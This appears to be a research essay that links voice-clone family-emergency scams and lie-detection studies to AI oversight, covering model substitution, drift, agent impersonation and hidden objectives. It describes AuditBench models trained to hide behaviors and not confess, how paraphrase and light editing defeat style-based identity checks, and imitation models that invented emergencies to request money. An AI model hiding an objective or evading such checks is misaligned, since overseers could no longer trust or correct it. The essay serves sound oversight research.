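Among the 25 pairs who felt close, the gap between the judges' accuracy with friends and with strangers grew from 6 to 28 points. More than half of that growth came from the judges getting worse with strangers, which is hard to explain as a benefit of friendship. Their accuracy with friends rose from 56% to 66%, but the rise was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). A 2002 study by Anderson and colleagues also found that only close friends improved over six months, so the pattern is probably not due to chance.

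The middle column of the table shows that after five more months of friendship, close friends did no better with the old recordings and improved only on new ones. Morris and colleagues conclude that the judges had not become much better at reading their friends, but that the friends had become easier for them to read. If so, people read a close friend better partly because of how that friend behaves toward them. A scammer with a clone of the friend's voice has no such history with the listener, so the listener's past success at reading the friend may be a poor predictor of how they would do with an impostor.

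In daily life, people's lies to those they feel close to are also discovered more often. For *Everyday Lies in Close and Casual Relationships* (1998), DePaulo and Kashy had 77 students and 70 other adults keep a diary of their conversations and lies for a week, then asked whether each lie had been discovered. The link between emotional closeness and discovery was statistically significant for the students and for the two groups combined.

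However, knowing someone for longer made no clear difference, and the adults' lies were less likely to be discovered by people they saw often. DePaulo and Kashy suggest that people have to care about the truth before time and knowledge help them find it. This matters for voices because people become familiar with a voice through exposure, and in the diaries exposure alone gave no protection.

People can also discover a lie without hearing it in the liar's voice. Sanchez reports that when Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had detected a past lie, most described information from other people, physical evidence or similar sources. Close friends may discover more lies because they share acquaintances and hear what really happened. A parent on a scam call can't get that kind of information until she hangs up.

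### Believing by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine, who worked with McCornack on the early studies, no longer thinks of trust as a flaw in judgment. His truth-default theory holds that people believe what they hear without considering whether it is a lie, until something triggers suspicion. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine explains that he had planned to call it "Truth Bias Theory" but changed the name, partly because "bias" sounds negative. The two ideas also differ in that a biased judge considers both whether a statement is true and whether it is a lie, then favors one answer, while someone in the default state doesn't consider the question at all.

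Levine argues that believing by default is usually good for people, because communication could not function if listeners had to verify everything and because most people are honest most of the time. *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (2025) also describes people as generally honest and most of their lies as fairly harmless or well meant.

DePaulo and Kashy make a similar argument about close relationships. The students in their study told about 27 lies per 100 conversations with friends and 48 per 100 with acquaintances and strangers, so it is reasonable to trust friends more. The same trust looks like an error in a laboratory test where half the statements are lies. Mothers are an exception, since the students told them about 46 lies per 100 conversations. But a conversation contains many statements, so most of what the students told their mothers was presumably true.

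A mother judges how far to trust her daughter by the daughter's record of honesty. If she mistakes a stranger's voice for her daughter's, she will judge the stranger by that record too, even though it isn't evidence of the stranger's honesty.

Levine (2021) writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people detect almost no lies when nothing prompts them to think about deception. His favorite example is that psychologists often have an assistant pose as another participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it. But the participants have never met the assistant, and some may have doubts they don't voice, as several students did in the cloned-voice interviews by Wenger and colleagues.

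More suspicion in general would not solve the problem. In the studies that Levine reviews, suspicion made people better at judging lies and worse at judging truths, and these effects roughly cancelled out. He recommends suspicion where deception is common or would do a lot of harm, and advises people to consider what someone says and whether it fits the facts, instead of how honest the person seems.

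An experiment from his laboratory shows how much the right question can help. Students played a trivia game for money and had a chance to cheat while the experimenter was out of the room. Afterward, an interviewer asked whether they had cheated. People who watched the recordings were right 50% of the time or less when the follow-up question was "Why should I believe you?" They were right 70% of the time when the interviewer instead asked what the student's partner would say, according to the National Communication Association. Only the honest students knew the answer. A parent could use the same approach on the phone if the caller gave her a chance to ask.

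### How the script prevents doubt and checking

The usual family emergency script makes such questions hard to ask. The caller opens in distress, so the listener has an innocent explanation for an odd voice and hears only a little speech. Del Mastro had no chance to ask her daughter where she was or what had happened.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people under time pressure rely on rules of thumb instead of verifying what they hear, and that a live conversation leaves little room to reflect. It also cites a study by Tu and colleagues in which people often complied with scam calls despite voicing suspicion, so noticing something wrong does not always stop a payment.

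Callers demand secrecy to keep the target away from anyone who might doubt the story, especially the real relative. The strongest doubts in the Barclay case came from outsiders. An outsider doesn't share the parent's fear and may think to ask whether anyone has called the daughter.

When the caller hands the phone to a supposed lawyer, officer or kidnapper, the imitation ends before the parent has heard much of it. The second speaker doesn't have to sound like anyone in particular. The hand-over also shifts the parent's attention from whether the caller is her daughter to how she can get her daughter home.

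A scam can rely on this second role alone. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) draws a five-stage script from real voice-phishing cases. The caller poses as a prosecutor and tells the target that they are caught up in a criminal case, and no relative is involved. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a study of software that tries to predict how a scam call will develop, includes a kidnapping call in which the son never speaks. A stranger from an "international finance center" says that a gang is holding him abroad and demands a million yuan immediately.

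The software missed that call, which the paper labels an "abrupt demand", but it gave early warning of a customer-service scam. In that scam, the caller offered a coupon, then asked the target to install an app, and only then requested a payment of five yuan. Many scammers have to build trust in small steps like these. Someone who claims to have your son can ask for money almost immediately because you already care about him.

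### Seven staged calls

*"You Creep! It Really Worked!"* (2025) tested a cloned-voice scam with seven pairs of relatives or friends. In each pair, one person let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from what appeared to be a trusted number. The researchers then analyzed the participants' accounts for common themes.

The researchers found that the familiar voice and trusted number were highly effective at persuading people to do what the caller asked. Participants on both sides of the call thought such a scam would work particularly well in a family emergency, such as an arrest, a car accident or a child held for ransom. The only immediate defense they could suggest was a code word.

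This is direct evidence that knowing a speaker does not reliably protect against a clone, and it is more realistic than any listening test. But seven calls are too few to establish a success rate. Even if all seven people had complied, the true rate could be as low as about 59%. In interviews, people can explain why they went along with the caller, as far as they know, but their answers can't show how often others would.

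The study also had no comparison group. Every call combined a familiar voice with a familiar number, and someone who sees their daughter's name on the screen has mostly decided who is calling before anyone speaks. To measure the effect of the cloned voice, the researchers would have needed to make some calls from the same number in a stranger's voice.

### What the clone adds

A scam can succeed without a cloned voice and still succeed much more often with one. If people paid before cloning existed, pressure may be the main reason they pay, and the kidnapping call without the son's voice supports this, but neither shows that the clone adds little. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 in 1,000 calls worked when a stranger mumbled through a bad line, and 30 in 1,000 work with a clone. The old scam would have been profitable, and the clone would still have tripled the number of victims.

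Voice and pressure may also depend on each other. A parent might become suspicious if a caller claiming to be their daughter sounded like a stranger, and a good clone removes that reason for suspicion. Fear and haste then keep the parent from checking other doubts. If so, it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the loss, because many victims would have kept their money if either had been missing.

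The largest relevant experiment is *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* (2026), which gave each of 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of one scam call and asked whether they would comply. In the most effective call, a cloned voice posed as a sister in distress, and 36.1% said they would or might comply. For a "police-grandma" call in a human voice, the figure was 24.1%. The difference can't be attributed to the cloned voice, because the two calls also told different stories. The figure was 32.6% for a human caller who asked for a donation without posing as a relative, although agreeing to donate is a smaller commitment than agreeing to pay a ransom.

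The researchers conclude that the message and its delivery matter more than a perfect voice, because ratings of the caller's persuasiveness best predicted compliance. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the same people gave both the ratings and the answers about compliance, and someone inclined to comply would naturally call the caller persuasive. Callers who sounded more human also tended to be rated more persuasive, so the ratings don't separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. The cloned voice was not that of the participant's own sister, so the experiment could not measure what a familiar voice adds.

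Some evidence suggests that the sound of a voice can persuade people by itself. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones*, an interview with a researcher, describes experiments in which AI voices persuaded consumers more when the timbre was closer to the listener's own, even after allowing for gender and pitch. Close relatives often sound alike, so a clone of a daughter's voice might be slightly more persuasive to her parents for this reason. However, the experiments involved selling products, and the effect may not carry over to ransom demands.

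To separate the effect of the voice from the effect of pressure, researchers would have to vary the two independently. Bhatti and colleagues did this by recording four scam scripts in synthetic and human voices, each in a calm and an urgent version. They asked 22 people which voices were AI, and the listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. But the experiment used just two synthetic and two human voices, none of which the listeners knew, and it tested whether people could identify AI, not whether they would pay.

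A family version of the experiment would need four kinds of call, all making the same request. The caller would use either a clone of a relative's voice or a stranger's voice while claiming to be that relative, and would tell either an urgent story or a calm one. If pressure accounts for nearly all of the compliance, the stranger's voice should succeed about as often as the clone on the urgent calls. If the clone persuades by its sound alone, it should raise compliance on the calm calls too. If it works mainly by keeping frightened people from becoming suspicious, it should raise compliance mostly on the urgent calls.

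Researchers could add calls in which the real relative reads the same lines, to count how often people reject the real person. Afterward, they could play everyone the real and cloned recordings in a quiet room and ask them to identify the clones. If someone who complied on the phone can now identify the clone, they didn't comply because they were unable to tell the voices apart.

Such an experiment would have to be far larger than the 2025 study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 24% to 36%, researchers would need about 225 people for each kind of call, or 900 in all. They also couldn't ethically tell parents that a child had been kidnapped, so they would have to use a milder emergency and a smaller request. Even the urgent calls would then put people under much less pressure than Del Mastro faced.

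## What it means to know an AI model, and what could differ unnoticed

An overseer is a person or automated system that judges whether an AI model is behaving acceptably. Few overseers are as frightened or rushed as someone receiving a scam call, and many can reread an output or ask for another. But they can also come to know a model well, and how useful that knowledge is depends on what they know and how the model has changed.

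### Who oversees models

People who test a model for its developer usually know it both from talking with it and from measurements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both. Before a launch, the company's experts spend a long time talking with the new model to get a feel for how it behaves, which they call "vibe checks". OpenAI also scores the model on sets of test questions and gives a small number of users the new version to measure how they rate and use it.

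Outside auditors rely more on measurement, since they often see only the text a model returns. Staff who review the work of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser) learn where it makes mistakes. A programmer who has read hundreds of an agent's changes may know that it handles dates badly and check those lines first. Everyday users know a model mainly by its style, such as how long its answers are, how it opens them, and how readily it agrees. They may have spent more hours with it than any tester, but they seldom keep count of what they see. Automated monitors only compare a model's behavior with rules or with a record of its past behavior, and someone has to choose how large a departure sets off an alarm.

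A feel for style is the closest of these to knowing a voice, because it comes from exposure and is hard to explain to a colleague. An overseer who has a sense of where a model errs seems harder to fool, but that depends on which errors the overseer knows about. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited services that resell access to well-known models. One service claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Tested separately, Qwen2.5-7B got 42.9% of a set of graduate-level science questions right, against 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini. On competition mathematics it scored 3.3% against 14.4%, or about one problem in 30 instead of four.

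Someone who knew only how often GPT-4o-mini fails at science would probably have noticed nothing, but someone who knew which questions it fails on might have, since two models with the same score can miss different questions. A measured record is more exact than either kind of experience, and other people can check it, but it covers only what somebody thought to measure.

### Four cases

A model can differ from what its overseer expects in at least four ways.

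| Case | What the overseer is dealing with | Closest human parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Model substitution | A different model under the expected name | A voice clone |
| Drift | The expected model, after an update or a serving fault | A relative who has changed or is ill |
| Agent impersonation | An outside agent that uses a trusted model's name | A caller with a faked number |
| Hidden objective | The expected model, with an aim that its ordinary outputs don't show | A real acquaintance who lies |

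Substitution and agent impersonation are both forms of impersonation, but they differ in who does it. In a substitution, the overseer contacts the right provider, which supplies the wrong model. In agent impersonation, an outsider uses the model's name.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines **model substitution** as a provider using another model while claiming to use the specified one, intentionally or not. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family, or a retrained variant of the original. Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and tested 24 model listings at three of them. Eleven listings failed an identity test. Two listings sold as GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues treat such a match as evidence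 of substitution, not proof, and draw no conclusion about the resellers' intent.

A provider can also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, considers this case and notes that no single response would reveal the substitution.

A substitution can also go unnoticed without being secret. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could move a sensitive conversation from the user's chosen model to another, one message at a time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users could not turn the switching off, and it wasn't particularly clear when it happened. A user who didn't think to ask was in much the same position as the people in Fenn and colleagues' phone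 study.

**Drift.** OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year without changing its name. The April 25, 2025 update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. Faults can also change a model's behavior without anyone intending it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025.

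An overseer who recognizes a model after it has drifted is right that it is the same model, just as a mother is right when she recognizes her daughter on the phone even though her daughter has a cold. But recognition is much less useful to the overseer, who needs to know how the model behaves now, than to the mother, who mostly needs to know who is calling.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls agent impersonation "trusted agent spoofing", which means posing as a legitimate agent so that users, services or other agents trust what the impostor sends. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports a large case using figures from the security firm Cequence. In one week of October 2026, attackers testing stolen usernames and passwords visited an online marketplace 414,210 times under the name of a widely used consumer AI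 agent. That was about one and a half times the number of visits all genuine agents made that week to the sites Cequence counted, across five industries.

The attackers only had to use the agent's name, without imitating how it worked. Every visit went to the sign-in page and produced an error, which would look odd for an agent that people use to shop.

The name on a screen can mislead a company's staff in the same way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how a compromised agent could forge the label on its results so that a reviewer's dashboard shows them as a trusted agent's work.

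**Hidden objective.** Here the model is the one the overseer expects, and it behaves normally where people are watching. The clearest examples are artificial. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 language models hidden behaviors, some subtle and some overt, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator's success at uncovering the behaviors varied greatly with the training method, and models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Because the researchers implanted these behaviors, the models can't show how often a hidden objective would arise by accident.

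A perfect identity check would not reveal a hidden objective. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a credential can prove which model an agent is running, but not that the agent is carrying out the intentions of the person it works for. Research on truth bias therefore applies better to hidden objectives than research on clones does. The parents in Evans and colleagues' study knew whose child was on the screen, but this did not help them spot the child's lies.

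The parallel has limits, since a model can have a hidden objective without ever making a false statement. The overseer's experience may also be less informative than a parent's. Suppose a hidden objective showed in 1% of the outputs that someone checked (an invented figure), and each output was independent. Then 500 clean outputs would be about 150 times as probable from a model without the objective, so long experience would be good evidence. If the objective never showed while people were watching, any number of clean outputs would be equally probable with or without it.

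### When it is still the same model

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the obvious candidate for what makes it the same model from one day to the next. Its outputs also depend on its instructions, its tools and the software that runs it, and a company can change any of these without changing the weights or the model's name.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes that Anthropic made to its programming agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did on a task. Then a bug in the handling of stored conversations began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour, which made the model seem forgetful and repetitive. Finally, Anthropic added a limit on the length of answers to the system prompt, the standing instructions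 that accompany every request. One later evaluation measured a 3% drop due to this limit. Programmers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected, so the two groups got different behavior from the same weights.

New tools can also let a model do new kinds of harm. When a model that could only draft emails gains the ability to send them, a long record of good drafts is weak evidence about what it will send.

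According to *API-TAIL*, honest companies that run someone else's model differ in how much randomness they allow, whether they penalize repetition and what default instructions they add, and they usually don't document these choices. TokenRhythm's test for substitution therefore treats 16 to 19 different setups as legitimate in each experiment. Some of these setups penalize repeated words because the developer of one of the models does so on its own service. Without them, the test would have flagged that service as a fake.

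Accepting so much legitimate variation makes substitute models harder to catch, just as a mother who allows for colds and bad phone lines is easier to fool with a voice clone. When TokenRhythm recalibrated two older tests to accept the same range of setups, neither test caught a provider that used a substitute model for 10% of 200 requests.

Two honest services can differ enough for software to tell them apart. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of providers that offered nominally the same model. Using the text of eight responses at a time, software told the two providers apart with a score of 1.00 for one model, 0.85 for another and 0.67 for a third, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The providers also stored the weights at different numerical precision, so the comparison can't show whether the precision or something else about the service made the difference.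 The same paper's audit for substitution barely detected a change in randomness alone.

A service can also pass an identity test and still perform much worse than the original. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the models that three resellers sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched it, two of them closely. Yet all three got only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. Either the resellers had the right model and something else in their setup was badly wrong, or the identity test was mistaken.

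A customer checking a bill may care mainly about the weights. An overseer needs to ask whether anything has changed that could alter the behavior they judged, and the answer can depend on the behavior. For example, a limit on answer length might spoil a model's code without affecting which dangerous requests it refuses.

### Style as evidence of identity

Software can often tell which model wrote a text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "exceedingly high accuracy" for classifiers trained on models' outputs. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found that they could distinguish even models trained on exactly the same data, and that a different random seed in training could be enough to make models distinguishable. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which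 of eight models, each from a different family, wrote a text. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

So style is good evidence for telling apart models from unrelated families, but it is much weaker for close relatives, and a cheaper substitute or an updated version is often a close relative. When Modarres and colleagues asked the classifier to choose between two Llama models, it was right 61% to 72% of the time, depending on the pair, where guessing would give 50%. If its errors were evenly divided between the two models, it would answer "the expected model" only about 1.6 to 2.6 times as often when that was true as when it was false. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) also found that its classifier, given a single output, identified the model's family 80.4% of the time but the individual model only 49.6% of the time.

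The features that a user would notice first are also the easiest to change. Using only features such as length, layout, punctuation and repetition, Modarres and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 52% of the texts from the eight families. That fell to 26% after they trimmed the beginning and end of each text and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. The classifier that used every kind of feature was more accurate, but its accuracy still fell from 81% to 56% after another model paraphrased the texts and the researchers then stripped them in the same way. A provider might not need to change the text that much. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that differences within a family can be subtle, and that instructions or light editing of the output can easily hide them.

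Models can also pick up each other's habits, because developers often train one model on another's outputs. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce what a larger "teacher" does. Modarres and colleagues tested three such pairs, and their classifier told student from teacher 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time. Distillation evidently doesn't always make a student write like its teacher. But nobody had trained these students to pass for their teachers, and a substitute built to deceive could be a closer match. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained copies of commercial language systems that users would have struggled to tell from the originals in ordinary use.

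These figures are for single texts, and an overseer may see hundreds. Even at 61% accuracy per text, a majority vote over about 100 texts would be right about 99% of the time if the errors were independent and all the texts came from one model. This is an argument for long experience, but it doesn't apply if a provider replaces one answer in ten.

The classifiers had also learned from hundreds of labeled texts by each candidate, an advantage most overseers lack. An overseer who knows only the expected model can notice when an answer is unusual for it, but without samples from the likely substitutes, they can't tell how often a substitute would give an answer that looks normal for the expected model.

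## Whether people who know a model or an author well notice a substitute

Most tests of whether people can spot a substitute for a writer they know well use a language model to imitate a human author, which is the closest text equivalent of a voice clone. Tests that substitute one model for another are much harder to find.

### Experts on Daniel Dennett

For *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett ten questions, on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, and collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded model answers that were too short, and two more for other reasons, but did not select answers for being convincing. Judges saw all five answers to a question and had to choose Dennett's,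 so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Twenty-five experts on Dennett, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of his work, picked out his answer 51% of the time. The researchers had predicted at least 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog scored 48%, although only 18% of them had read more than a thousand pages of Dennett. People recruited online, most of whom had never heard of him, were asked to pick the answer of "the actual human philosopher". They were right 24% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing.

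Some knowledge of Dennett, or of philosophy, therefore helped a good deal. It is unclear whether deep knowledge helps further, since experts could be anywhere from half a question worse than blog readers to one question better, out of ten. With five options, a score of 51% corresponds to a d-prime of about 1. A judge with that sensitivity would be right about 77% of the time when choosing between Dennett's answer and a single imitation.

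The experts did best, at 80% and 76%, on questions about two fellow philosophers, David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor. Some participants noticed that Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry" and the model had not. The experts did worst on whether a robot could have beliefs. Five of the 25 chose Dennett's answer, while 11 chose the same machine answer. Dennett had written that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, and he later said he wished he had added a sentence. His answer seemed to conflict with some of his early work, so an expert who remembered that work had a reason to reject it. Among people recruited online, 18 of the 47 who got this question picked his answer. That is a larger share than among the experts, but the numbers are small and the difference could be chance.

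On free will, too, more experts chose one of the machine answers than chose Dennett's own. That machine answer gave a standard argument for compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if physics determines everything we do, and Dennett was a well-known compatibilist. The experts knew Dennett by what he usually says, and a model trained on nearly everything he had published is good at producing that.

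### Friends in a text chat

Friends have an advantage over Dennett's readers because they know how someone writes in private. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), Guo, Zhu and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to build five imitations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. For each of 60 prompts, judges ranked the volunteer's real reply and the five imitations by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation, but five strangers who had only a basic profile did not.

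The strangers significantly preferred one imitation to the real replies. That imitation could look up the volunteer's old messages, but the researchers had not trained it on how the volunteer wrote. The friends found imitations without that training the least convincing. This is good evidence that friends notice what an imitation lacks, although the study involved one volunteer, 12 judges and a model that was small even for its time. Rosi and colleagues found something similar with cloned voices, which strangers tended to rate above the real recordings while friends did not.

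Friends make many mistakes when the imitation is better. In *IMPersona* (2025), Shi, Jimenez and colleagues had 114 people hold three-minute text chats, each with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. Participants then said whether they had been talking to a human or an AI. The models imitated twelve people in total.

| Who was typing | Taken for human | Sensitivity (d-prime) |
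|---|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% | |
| Small model trained on the person's full message history, with a memory system | 44.4% | 0.7 |
| The same model trained on 500 examples, with a memory system | 25.4% | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given sample messages and the memory system | 25.0% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o, given the same | 5.4% | 2.1 |

(The d-primes follow from the published percentages.)

In a study by Shi and colleagues, people easily spotted GPT-4o's imitation of their friend but did poorly against a much smaller model trained on the friend's messages. They were only about 1.6 times as likely to call the real person human as to call the best imitation human, and that imitation fooled some family members. Training such a model cost less than $5 in computing, and every model tested followed instructions to make up an emergency and request money. The study didn't use strangers as judges,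 though, so it can't show how much knowing the person helped.

Judges might do better with the real person and the imitation side by side. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested this with the lead author and 20 of his friends, who had known him for between two and 13 years. The imitation ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model by then, which could draw on a decade of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. The friends picked the real man in 13 of 20 games (65%, with a margin of error from 43% to 82%), so they may have been guessing or may have been fairly good at it. In ten other games, the AI and one of his friends both pretended to be him, and the judge chose the AI seven times, which could also be chance. When the researchers asked afterward whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 friends said they had suspected nothing.

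The friends still noticed flaws. The AI overused his emojis and opened three messages with "Yo bruh". When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't object, as the real man would have. Only someone who knew him could spot these faults of exaggeration and manner, but to detect the substitute, a friend who sees them must also decide that they outweigh everything that fits.

The rules also barred the friends from asking personal questions, such as what they had given him for his birthday, which would have been their best way to detect an impostor. They had to stick to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper. The results therefore measure recognition from style and are little guide to what a suspicious friend could establish by asking. One friend got it right because the real man happened to mention New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party.

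Wellyanto and colleagues also ran the game without AI, in ten groups of three people who knew each other well. Judges correctly told their friend from another friend's imitation in 17 of 30 rounds. The closest-knit group failed every round, while the next two closest groups got every round right. With only three rounds per group, this may be chance, but a plausible explanation is that people who know each other very well are also better equipped to imitate each other.

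### People who know how models write

Much stronger evidence that familiarity helps people notice a substitute comes from people who work with language models every day. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid five such people to read 300 nonfiction articles, half of them machine-written, and judge whether a person or a machine wrote each one. The five received no feedback on their answers. Their majority vote was wrong about one article.

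On the first 60 articles, these five experts caught 92.7% of the machine-written ones on average and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, a d-prime of about 3.3. Four people who never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing, caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%, a d-prime of 0.1. They were nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale compared with 4.4.

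Nine people is a small sample, and one of the five experts was selected for scoring well in a first trial. Russell and colleagues recruited the other four because their working habits were similar to the top scorer's. Everyone recruited this way did about as well, which would be unlikely if habits didn't matter.

The experts' comments show that they knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. The experts also knew that humans make more grammatical errors than models, whereas the inexperienced readers expected humans to make fewer. In effect, the experts had learned from their daily work roughly how much more often a model than a journalist writes a given phrase.

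Such knowledge can go out of date. During the study OpenAI released o1-pro, which none of the experts had seen before. Four of them still caught at least 90% of its articles. The fifth, who had caught 93% in the previous round, caught 17%, and then none after the researchers told o1-pro which clues to avoid. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. Another expert, who had never used Claude, relied heavily on the list of overused words, but Claude overuses different ones. This reader caught 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. The majority vote stayed accurate because the five experts relied on different clues. An overseer working alone wouldn't have had four other readers to correct these mistakes.

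This study is also not evidence that frequent users would notice a model substitution, because their task was to tell machine-written articles from human-written ones. Most of them did just as well with Claude's articles as with GPT-4o's, including three who had never used Claude. Many of their clues must therefore fit both models, and those clues would not help them tell whether one model had replaced the other.

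Even for telling machines from people, experience may help only with longer texts. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 284 people had five-minute text conversations, with some trying to tell whether their partner was a human or an AI. Neither their knowledge of language models nor how often they used chatbots consistently predicted their accuracy. This fits Russell and colleagues' result better than it first appears to, because their weak group included people who used language models, just not for writing, and an article offers many more words to judge than a short chat does.

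### GPT-4o and its successor

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained within hours that the new model was cold and robotic, and the company brought GPT-4o back as an option a day later, VentureBeat reported. Because OpenAI had announced the change, the complaints don't show whether users would have noticed it on their own.

An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two models blind. Visitors repeatedly chose the better of two replies to the same prompt and learned at the end which model they had favored. Among those who chose to post their results, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5, though they may not be representative of all visitors. The votes also don't show whether users recognized the model they were used to, because someone who could tell the models apart every time might prefer either one.

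The developer's instructions to the models are more informative. They required both to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". That suggests regular users could have identified GPT-4o from the layout and length of its replies, both of which a provider could easily copy. Nobody seems to have published a test that asked regular users to identify their usual model's replies and counted how often they rejected real ones.

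### Noticing without acting

Before OpenAI launched the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, several of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because it had done well on the company's test questions and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began to withdraw the update three days after the launch was complete, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

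Here the testers sensed a problem, but whoever approved the launch had to decide how much weight to give that feeling when all the numbers favored launching. One person can also notice something wrong and not act on it. Several of the students in Wenger and colleagues' interviews thought the cloned voice was odd but still gave it their ID numbers.

The testers were right that something was wrong, but none of them specifically flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy to check their impression against. Updates are also supposed to make a model feel different, so to judge how seriously to take "slightly off", OpenAI needed to know how often testers said it about updates that turned out fine. Its account doesn't include that figure. If testers say it about most updates, the decision to launch looks more reasonable than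 OpenAI now thinks.

OpenAI has since committed to letting such judgments block a launch even when the metrics look good. This makes it less likely that a problem will be missed, but also delays some harmless updates.

Anthropic had a comparable failure a few months later. Users complained while the three serving faults of August 2025 were degrading some of Claude's answers, but the company acknowledged that September that its own evaluations had not detected the problem. The faults affected only some requests, so one user could get poor answers while another saw nothing unusual, and complaints about a model's quality never stop entirely. In both cases, people who used the model sensed something that the standard tests missed. These two incidents are the best real-world support for relying on experience with a model, but they became public because something had gone wrong. Nobody has counted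 how often users were sure a model had changed when it hadn't.

### Checking a machine that is usually right

Long experience with a reliable system can also make people look less closely. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, usually because it has worked well so far and the person has other things to do. Automation bias means relying on a system's advice instead of searching and judging for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when someone does nothing because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when someone follows advice that the available evidence contradicts.

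Both terms come from research on cockpits and control rooms. The usual reference is a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who argued that the two problems overlap because attention is central to both. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The kind of expertise that helped Russell's readers may therefore not help an overseer who has stopped reading.

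It can be rational to stop looking closely. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in 500 changes to a program, and a careful review takes ten minutes (both figures are invented). A reviewer who checks everything will spend about 83 hours for each mistake found. If the mistakes are easy to fix later, skimming may be a better use of the time. But that calculation depends on the agent's record, and after a model substitution or an update, the record belongs to a different system. A reviewer who has stopped looking closely is less likely to notice the change. Rarity also makes detection harder, as it does for people who screen for fake IDs.

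People who do keep checking often check only where they have learned that a system makes mistakes. An update can make this selective checking less reliable even if it makes the system more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short companion to a longer paper by Bansal and colleagues, describes experiments in which workers labeled objects with help from an automated adviser called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's recommendation, which was right 80% of the time at first, or press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer but carried a cost, representing the effort of doing the work themselves. The workers gradually learned when to trust Marvin, and found this easier when its errors followed a simple rule and occurred every time the rule applied.

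The researchers then updated Marvin. Workers and Marvin together did better than before when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but worse when it introduced new ones, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

In a hypothetical example, a model handles 100 cases and gets 20 wrong, all of one type. A user who knows this does those 20 by hand and accepts the model's answers on the other 80, so no errors get through. After an update, the model gets those 20 right but gets ten of the others wrong. Its accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but the user still does the same 20 by hand, which is no longer necessary, and accepts the ten new errors.

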